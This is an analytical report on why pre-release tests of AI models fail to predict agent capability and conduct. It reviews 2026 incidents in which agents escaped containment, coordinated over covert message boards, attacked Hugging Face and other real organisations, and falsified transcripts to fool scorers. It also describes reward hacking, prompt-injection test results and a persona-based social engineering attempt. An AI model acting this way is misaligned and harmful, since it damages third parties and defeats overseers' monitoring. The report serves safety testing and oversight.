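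### What cheaper tokens leave unequal

If the price of tokens falls tenfold, a tester and an attacker with fixed budgets can both buy ten times as many. Suppose the tester's budget used to buy a two-hour horizon and the attacker's a 14-hour one. If AISI's relationship between tokens and horizons still held, their horizons would become about 9 and 63 hours. The ratio would stay the same, but the gap, which covers the tasks only the attacker could reach, would grow from 12 hours to 54. The gap would shrink only once scores levelled off, as they already have in some fields.

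Timing also favours the attacker, because a developer tests before release, at that day's prices, while users can wait for prices to fall. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that if an ability starts out very expensive, when it reaches society depends on how fast it gets cheaper, not on when training ends. A test result can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

Testers also need calendar time, which more money can't provide. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs needed to evaluate a model's horizon should take about a day, but the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to check for cheating. Longer tasks will add to this time. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 4,000 hours of human work in late 2028. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would need 33 days for a single attempt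 at such a task. If OpenAI releases a model every two or three months, as Brown estimates, testers would have little time for a second attempt before the next release.

The gap may also grow with the number of users. Suppose a dangerous request succeeds once in 10,000 independent attempts. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success, but a million attempts by users would produce about 100 successes.

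Harnesses improve after release, and so do models that keep the same name. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer one. The newer version completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before.

Testers also have some advantages. AISI's simulated networks are undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so a success there may not carry over to a well-run company. When prices fall, testers can also retest an old model with a larger budget or a better harness. That could remove much of the delay, but only if someone keeps testing after release.

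### Reasons growth might slow

Much recent progress came from longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they use a model. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model Anthropic probably trained it from. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. It would have gained only 6 points with reasoning of equal length, and the other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. On two other benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain.

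On such benchmarks, each equal gain in score requires multiplying the number of tokens by a constant factor. Ord treats these logarithmic returns as a serious limit, since costs grow exponentially while scores rise linearly. Horizons respond more strongly than scores, so a 20-fold increase in budget that adds a modest number of points to a hacking score can make the horizon seven times as long.

Repeating attempts is an expensive way to complete tasks beyond the horizon, so long tasks become cheap only when developers build better models. Under the half-life model, a task four times as long as the horizon takes 16 attempts on average, compared with two for a task at the horizon. Each attempt is also four times as long, so each success costs 32 times as much. With κ = 0.6, it costs about 10 times as much.

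Developers may find that harder too. Ord notes that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which rewards successful answers, began as a small part of training. Companies could increase it 10 or 100 times before doubling the total cost of training, but they can do that only once. The supply of chips also limits growth, but like high prices, it limits mass use far more than a single attack.

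Gains in efficiency have so far outpaced these limits. Ruiloba Portilla's lower estimate is that costs fall 27-fold a year. At that rate, falling costs make up for a 20-fold difference in budget in about 11 months. Users who stay with an old model won't get the full reduction, but an attacker can switch to a new one.

AI may now be speeding up the research that produces such gains. A METR study of Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no strong diminishing returns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't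 check much of the study.

### Forecasts so far

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By 5 March, Cotra already thought this prediction was too low. If the working week reported in November is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figure, it is at the top of the range Cotra gave in January.

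On 6 November, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion three days later, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Compounding is the weakest step in both arguments, because a measured doubling of research speed doesn't show that the faster research will double the speed again.

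The slower forecasts concern reliability. In May 2025, Ord estimated that agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes that spring, so agents would reach 99% success on hour-long tasks around 2029. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, Ord's model gives early 2027 instead, or early 2028 with κ = 0.6. Naam's comparison, published on 21 November 2026, suggests a longer wait for everyday work.

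An attacker doesn't need 99% reliability, so the 50% trend matters more for the gap between testing and misuse. If the 50% horizon is now 40 hours, it will reach about ten working weeks by November 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or a little over three if it doubles every seven months, as it did before. After a year, an assessor would therefore need tasks at least three times as long, and perhaps ten times as long, to find the newest agents' limits.

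## Whether tests of a model predict how an agent built on it behaves

Token budgets and time horizons concern what an agent can do. A company that deploys an agent also needs to know what it will do, such as whether it will follow its instructions or obey orders a stranger has hidden in a web page. Researchers call this tendency a model's propensity, and it depends on circumstances even more than ability does.

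Tabassi and colleagues report that agents that do well on safety benchmarks for models often fail when testers attack the whole system. Between testing and real use, a company or its customers may change the model's reasoning time, tools, permissions, instructions, memory or version, as well as the outside text it reads and the other agents it interacts with.

### Long runs and impossible tasks

The most direct evidence on reasoning budgets comes from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software store. Wijk and Cotra work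 at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI found that agents joined this message board more often at higher reasoning effort. It also found that they mostly discussed tasks that nobody had solved. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks on the board came from that set. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

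(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Longer runs could show more misconduct even if a model's conduct does not get worse the longer it thinks. An agent that runs for longer has more chances to find the board. If the chance of finding and joining it were a constant 1% per million tokens, 10% of agents would join within 10 million tokens and 63% within 100 million, with no change in their attitude to rules. An agent also stops when it solves its task, so a large budget mainly lengthens the runs of agents that are stuck. The long runs may therefore largely be the ones with impossible tasks.

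OpenAI published separate results for effort and difficulty, but to distinguish the two effects it would have to show how participation changed with effort among solvable tasks and among unsolved ones. If participation rose only among unsolved tasks, developers could prevent much of the problem by removing broken tasks and giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done. If it also rose among solvable tasks, long runs would be risky even when the task could be done.

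The evidence that difficulty matters is somewhat stronger, because the agents' reasoning shows how it affects them. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI also describes a training run in May in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents it couldn't open. It tried to break into the same software store to reach the internet. Even so, the 93% figure can't be attributed to difficulty alone, because agents with unsolved tasks also had the most time to find the board.

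A target that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked through the intended flaw, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models solved some of these targets another way.

Some of the reasoning budgets were far larger than any OpenAI offers its customers, so the results are most relevant to large tests and to work inside AI companies, at least until long runs become cheap enough for everyone else.

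### Longer reasoning in controlled tests

Experiments that vary only the length of reasoning avoid these problems, and their results are mixed. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports models' answers to multiple-choice questions, such as how they felt about their developers' plan to replace them with a better assistant and unplug them. When the models reasoned for longer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became less willing to accept being turned off, OpenAI's o3 became slightly more willing, and DeepSeek's R1 hardly changed.

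This is weak evidence that long reasoning makes agents dangerous. Gema and colleagues focused on these questions because they showed the clearest trend, while results on most of their other safety questions were flat or noisy. The test also measured answers to multiple-choice questions rather than actions, and Claude Sonnet 4's responses often included doubts about whether its stated preference was real. Their recommendation to test models at every reasoning length that users can choose is more convincing than this example.

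They also found that longer reasoning can make a model worse at ignoring irrelevant material. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to count an apple and an orange in a question padded with mathematical distractions, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. An agent's history contains a lot of irrelevant text, so this weakness might matter more in a long job.

Early results suggested that more reasoning helps models follow rules under attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one experiment, the model had to look up an answer on a web page where the researchers had planted instructions to reply "COMPROMISED" instead. Planting instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. As the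 models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero. It didn't fall in the same way when the rule itself was vague, as with requests for advice that might or might not help someone commit a crime. Attackers kept finding wordings that worked, however long the model reasoned.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller, freely downloadable models. But when an attacker could access the intermediate reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models easier to attack.

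One possible explanation is that reasoning amplifies the tendencies a model already has from training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference compute adds the most protection to models that already resist attack well. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that in models that already had a partial tendency to cheat, longer chains of thought were associated with more of the internal activity linked to cheating. That evidence is only correlational, and the paper found no sign that longer reasoning creates the tendency in a well-behaved model.

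Studies of newer models don't settle the question. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained one model to write prompt injections and used it to attack GPT-5.6 Terra at three levels of effort. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) compared the Chinese model Qwen-Flash with its reasoning switched off and on. The technology news site VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's tests of a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8.

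| Model | What testers measured | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Says it accepts being turned off | 60% | 47% | Worse |
| o3 | Says it accepts being turned off | 72% | 76% | Slightly better |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Obeys an injection within ten tries | 48.4% | 43.6% | Slightly better |
| Qwen-Flash | Obeys a simple injection in banking tasks | 33.3% | 66.0% | Much worse |
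| Claude Opus 4.8 | Obeys an injection in a browser, with safeguards | 0% | 0.5% | Slightly worse |

The suggested reason for Qwen-Flash's result is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the attacker's instructions but not at spotting them. Even with this model, though, reasoning slightly reduced the success of one kind of attack in tasks that used the messaging service Slack.

An average can also hide changes in where an agent fails. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) compared how likely agents were to obey an injection in the same situations with reasoning off and on. The correlation was only 0.61, against 0.98 when only the settings that control randomness changed. An agent's behavior without reasoning therefore accounts for only about 37% of the variation in its behavior with reasoning, and a list of weak spots found in one mode will miss many of those in the other.

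Paying ChatGPT users can now set how much effort the model puts into a reply with a slider, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document for an August update. In its main document on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports performance as a curve over effort levels instead of a single score. The evidence above suggests that developers should report conduct this way too.

### Tools and permissions

An agent's tools determine how much harm its mistakes can do and influence which mistakes it makes. During training, OpenAI told one agent to publish a post on a practice social media site and set the post's "updated" time to a particular minute. The site had no button for that. The agent explored the machine, found that its browser had unrestricted privileges, used them to take full control of the machine, and changed the time. The training software counted this as a success, which made similar behaviour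 more likely.

OpenAI found that agents tried to get round their limits particularly often when a tool or internet connection they expected was missing or broken. This complicates the standard security advice to restrict permissions. If a company tests an agent with internet access and then removes that access for safety, the agent may start to look for another way to get online, which it had no reason to do in the test. The restriction still reduces risk if the agent can't get round it, but the company should test the agent again with the restriction in place.

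Tool errors can also be hard to notice. Jackson and Khan of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, describe an agent that analysed a table of Airbnb listings in New York. When they asked whether prices differed between boroughs, it fetched each borough's average price and spread but not the number of listings. It then ran a statistical test with an invented sample size of five, the number of boroughs. The code ran without errors, and the agent confidently reported the meaningless result.

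Tests of whole agents tend to give worse results than tests of a model's answers. Jackson and Khan cite one set of more than 350 tasks on which agents behaved unsafely in 51% to 73% of cases, and another of 2,000 cases on which no agent scored above 60% for safety. Those tasks are designed to elicit unsafe behavior, so the figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

### Instructions

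After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. It compared the simple instructions it normally gives research models with its production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request). The tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could fall more than 100-fold in the production set-up.

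This is the best evidence against reading too much into the break-in. A model that behaves badly in a bare test may behave far better as a product. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. It changed the harness and the instructions together, so the experiments don't show which one reduced the attacks. Its statement that the rate "can" fall also suggests a best case, and it didn't publish the starting rate. If the starting rate were 2%, a 100-fold reduction would turn 1,000 attacks in 50,000 runs into 10. That would be a huge improvement for agents that work alone, but less comforting where one agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others.

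The result also supports the claim that tests of a model don't predict how an agent built on it behaves. If a harness can change the rate of a behavior 100-fold, a customer can learn little from the rate measured for the model alone. The product's good result also doesn't apply to OpenAI's internal research, which uses the simpler instructions.

Clear instructions alone did not stop agents in ExploitGym from trying to bypass a restriction. According to Wijk and colleagues, the task told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this limit at length, then put enormous effort into getting round it.

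An innocuous instruction can also make a model give harmful answers. Jackson and Khan showed four older or smaller models examples of reckless financial advice, such as buying cryptocurrency for a child's education fund, and then asked about unrelated subjects. Without further instructions, the models gave harmful or misleading answers 0% to 6% of the time. When the researchers added a line to the system prompt telling the models to prioritise the pattern in the examples, the rate rose to 11% for Claude 3 Haiku, 67% for GPT-4o mini, 78% for Grok 3 mini and 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. When a user said that their nephew had eaten peanuts and his throat felt weird, Grok 3 mini called it a minor inconvenience and recommended biotech shares.

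Each percentage is based on only 18 answers, and an automatic grader gave substantially different results from the human reviewers. Still, for three of the four models, the percentages differ by too much to be chance. Engineers often add lines like "be consistent" or "follow the pattern" without thinking of them as safety changes.

Instructions can also make a model behave more safely. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the direct connection that software developers use, with no system prompt. It also found that those instructions improved Mythos 5.1's behaviour. A firm that builds an agent on the direct connection therefore can't assume that the agent will behave like the consumer product.

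### Untrusted input

Agents read web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote, and any of these can contain a prompt injection. A model's resistance to injections depends greatly on where it works. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no successful injection in 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded without safeguards, so some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others.

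More recent models resist prompt injection much better. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, 31.5% of injection attempts in a browser succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 50.7% against the earlier Sonnet 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings.

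Prompt injection remains a problem, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that it might never be fully solved. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

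Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks on one type of connection, whereas Anthropic used an attacker that rewrites its prompt injections after they fail. The trained attacker in *Climbing the Hill* succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra within ten tries in almost half of its tests. A fixed set of old attacks would probably have had a lower success rate, just as testing a model with a small token budget gives a low estimate of its ability.

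### Memory and updates

An agent that keeps notes between jobs may behave differently next month even if its developer changes nothing. Tabassi and colleagues point out that agents which adapt to their users can end up behaving very differently from one another, so a single score for a new agent can't describe them all. They also note that errors can build up over long jobs, and that researchers have barely begun to study how to test for this. An attacker can also plant false records in an agent's memory to influence it in later sessions, which Jackson and Khan list among the main risks specific to agents.

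ExploitGym gives an unplanned example of how inherited memory can affect an agent. One agent spent hours looking for ways to cheat on an impossible task. When a new agent started on the same task with a much larger budget, the first agent sent it a file of notes. Wijk and colleagues found that the new agent then set hundreds of other agents to work on ways to fool the test's scoring software. A test that starts every agent with an empty memory would not show how it behaves after receiving such a file. However, there is much less systematic evidence on memory than on injection, and one case can't show how common the problem is.

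Updates are easier to track, although different versions can share a name. After the August release, ChatGPT ran a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex still used the July version, so OpenAI had to distinguish them by month. A customer who reads that "GPT-5.6 Sol" passed a test needs to know which version was tested.

A newer version of a model isn't always safer. On OpenAI's test of known injections through connected services, GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% and GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3%, according to VentureBeat, so the share that got through rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. Resistance improved with GPT-6 Astra. Either kind of change makes earlier results out of date, but existing methods can handle this. For example, Jackson and Khan's team reruns its tests every night to catch changes in models, prompts and tools.

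### Other agents

Wijk and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour can change quickly in response to what other agents do. On 11 July, about 20% of the agents active on the message board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. After one of them found a way to read files on the company's servers, the share rose to more than 90% of the 533 agents active in that period. The models and their original tasks hadn't changed, but the agents now had a method that worked and many others were taking part.

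Peers seem to have mattered mainly because they offered something useful. An automatic analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring software. Only 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent, and 21 expressed a wish to help their peers. But some agents close to the end of their budgets put the group first, running experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, sometimes after other agents had pressed them to honour a commitment.

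The group occasionally showed restraint. One agent considered using a stolen email account to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent didn't send the email. No agent tried to alert a human to the attack, and only three to six considered it.

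These findings have limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release powered the rest. These shares don't show which model was more likely to join the attack, because nobody has published how many agents of each kind were active in the test.

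OpenAI thinks the agents learned to set up their own communication channels from training with an official collaboration tool. In a review of one training run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, while more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A tester who counted only the total number of cases would have missed that rise.

Testing one agent at a time can't detect any of this. Testers can run groups of agents before release, and ExploitGym shows that they would learn from doing so. But there are many more possible groups than agents, and a company can't reproduce its customers' or other companies' agents in its own laboratory.

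### How to show that bad conduct is rare

Companies want serious misconduct to be very rare, and rare events are expensive to rule out. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction p of independent runs, the chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

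Under the statistical rule of three, a hundred runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. Those would cost $3 million at $10 each, which is what AISI paid for a hacking run of 50 million tokens. If one run fails, the company needs about 474,000 runs in total.

By this rule, Opus 5 could fail in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, even though it had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. Where Jackson and Khan's experiment found a rate of zero, the true rate could be about 15%, because each model gave only 18 answers.

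Repeated runs of one scenario help less than the formula implies, because an agent that behaves well once in a given situation will probably do so again. Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of runs:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is how similar the results within a scenario are, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a company runs 3,000 scenarios 100 times each and ρ is 0.5, its 300,000 runs provide only as much information as about 5,900 independent runs. The upper limit is then about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The problem is worse for agents that can exchange messages, because thousands of them may fail together.

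Changing the harness weakens the evidence further, because the clean runs are evidence only about the set-up that produced them. If the company can argue that a change multiplies the failure rate by at most k, the limit becomes 3k/n. OpenAI's result shows that k can be around 100. Suppose a company gets 300,000 clean runs with a good production harness, and a customer then switches to a bare one that makes failures 100 times as common. The evidence now supports a limit of only 1 in 1,000. To keep the limit at 1 in 100,000, the company would have needed 30 million clean runs, which would have cost $300 million. If the company has no idea how large k is, it has to start testing again with the new harness.

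Testers need fewer runs when they know what triggers the misconduct. If impossible tasks with access to a shared channel made up 1 in 1,000 of an agent's jobs, 300 runs of such tasks without misconduct would show that the agent fails in less than 1% of them. These tasks would then add less than 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate. This is a good reason to build tests around impossible tasks, broken tools and other agents that misbehave, and doing so requires no new form of assurance before release.

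It requires the company to know how often the trigger occurs in real work, which the company can learn only by watching its agents in use. It also covers only triggers that someone has thought of. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board the day before it restarted its tests in July, but within two days agents had built a new one out of folder names.

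## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The testers had either failed to contain the agents or left them free to use the internet. As far as investigators can tell, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no larger aim.

Testers can fail to predict what an agent will try, fail to prevent it, fail to detect it, or fail to respond once somebody notices. It matters which failure occurred, because a better test before release might improve prediction but won't make staff act on an alarm.

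### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were passing messages through the shared software store. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

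Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before. They used it until 4 July, when their traffic crashed the store. A second alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found the intrusion, took the store offline and rebuilt it with tighter settings. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board, which responders had identified in June.

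The rebuild deleted the agents' messages but did not change how they behaved. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the old board and the route to the internet were open, and by the end of 8 July its agents had found replacements for both. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

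Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, was about a different attack, by its agents on its own systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords for security tools. On 20 July, the two companies compared stolen credentials, and OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. It began containing the incident that day.

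That was 23 days after the June alert. OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But staff had received a warning two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue, so another alert might not have been enough. One of OpenAI's new rules addresses this more directly. When an alert is in the most severe category, teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

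Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' conduct but not OpenAI's response, which was outside the agreed scope. They found that the 1,200 or so agents on the unauthorised channel exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret answer to any ExploitGym task. They could have submitted those answers and received full marks, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a second check, which OpenAI wasn't actually running, would catch them cheating.

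The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how it worked. In the investigators' analysis of 100 agents, about 60% had this as their main motive, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on stolen solutions in its account. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the attack would have been very hard to predict, because few testers would have thought to plan for agents that attack another company to learn about a nonexistent check.

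Agents also falsified evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, making the record show the wrong output for a command and, in some cases, a command they hadn't run. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the false outputs in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the logs are separate from those transcripts. Investigators and monitors both depend on such records, so a company can't assume that an agent under test will leave them unaltered.

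### AISI's test with open internet access

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July with seven models to compare two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which meant they didn't have to escape from anything to reach outside systems. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

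Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort. An agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate and left accounts that later agents found and used.

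In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent reasoned that the website hosting the project was probably real, but seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI says its evidence about what the agent believed is mixed.

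On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the behaviour had started on 25 July, so it may have continued for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. An agent that used a less conspicuous connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

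AISI has found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It doesn't attribute the absence of harm to its own safeguards. In several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and the outcome depended on people being careful. For example, one member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

### Anthropic's attacks on real companies

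OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, which also works with AISI. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

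In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognised that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry that supplies most Python software, and fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of these systems, which belonged to a security firm, to get further into the firm's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised that the company was real.

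The earliest of these three incidents took place in April, and the two companies that Anthropic reached before publishing hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting its review, so it could have found them months earlier if it had looked. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and which Anthropic disclosed in September. By then, it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

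Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

The new view rests on several experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in its reasoning in about 1% of cases. Researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went out of bounds about 45%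 of the time with or without the stronger signs. The model gave up its original route only when it was told outright in the tool output that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

Claude could reach real companies because the connection was open, but that doesn't explain why it kept going. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, and that it was reckless. A weakness of the replays is that they start in the middle of a long run, so the model may simply continue what it was doing. Another experiment suggests that this tendency is part of the problem. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

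### Broken tasks and flawed training

All three organisations gave agents tasks they couldn't complete as intended. Some of ExploitGym's targets were unsolvable. AISI misconfigured some prompts, so agents wrongly believed no solution existed within the rules. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model turned to the internet after failing to reach their fictional targets. But some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge.

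Unclear limits contributed too. AISI hadn't told its agents what they must not do online, and Anthropic's prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since the second sentence may be false. Better wording won't be enough on its own, since ExploitGym's agents ignored a clear limit.

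Some of the misbehaviour began in training. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that produced its research model, in part because some cheating earned rewards. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat. In simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model without that training misbehaved less. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment shows that flawed training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents.

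Anthropic had already spent about a month in the spring repairing its training environments, and had flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff underestimated the warnings they received in June.

### Where each organisation failed

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
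| Prediction | Failed. Staff had seen agents communicate and get online, but didn't foresee an attack on another company | Failed. Staff expected agents to use the internet only to get tools | Failed. Audits before release gave no warning |
| Prevention | Failed, both before and after the rebuild | Absent. AISI allowed internet access and didn't restrict its use | Failed. Nobody checked that the connection was closed |
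| Detection | Partly worked. Alerts came early, but Hugging Face found the intrusion first | Slow. General monitoring raised an alert after up to three days | Failed for months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search |
| Response | Failed in June and early July | Worked within about an hour of the alert | Worked once the search began, though the search missed one incident |

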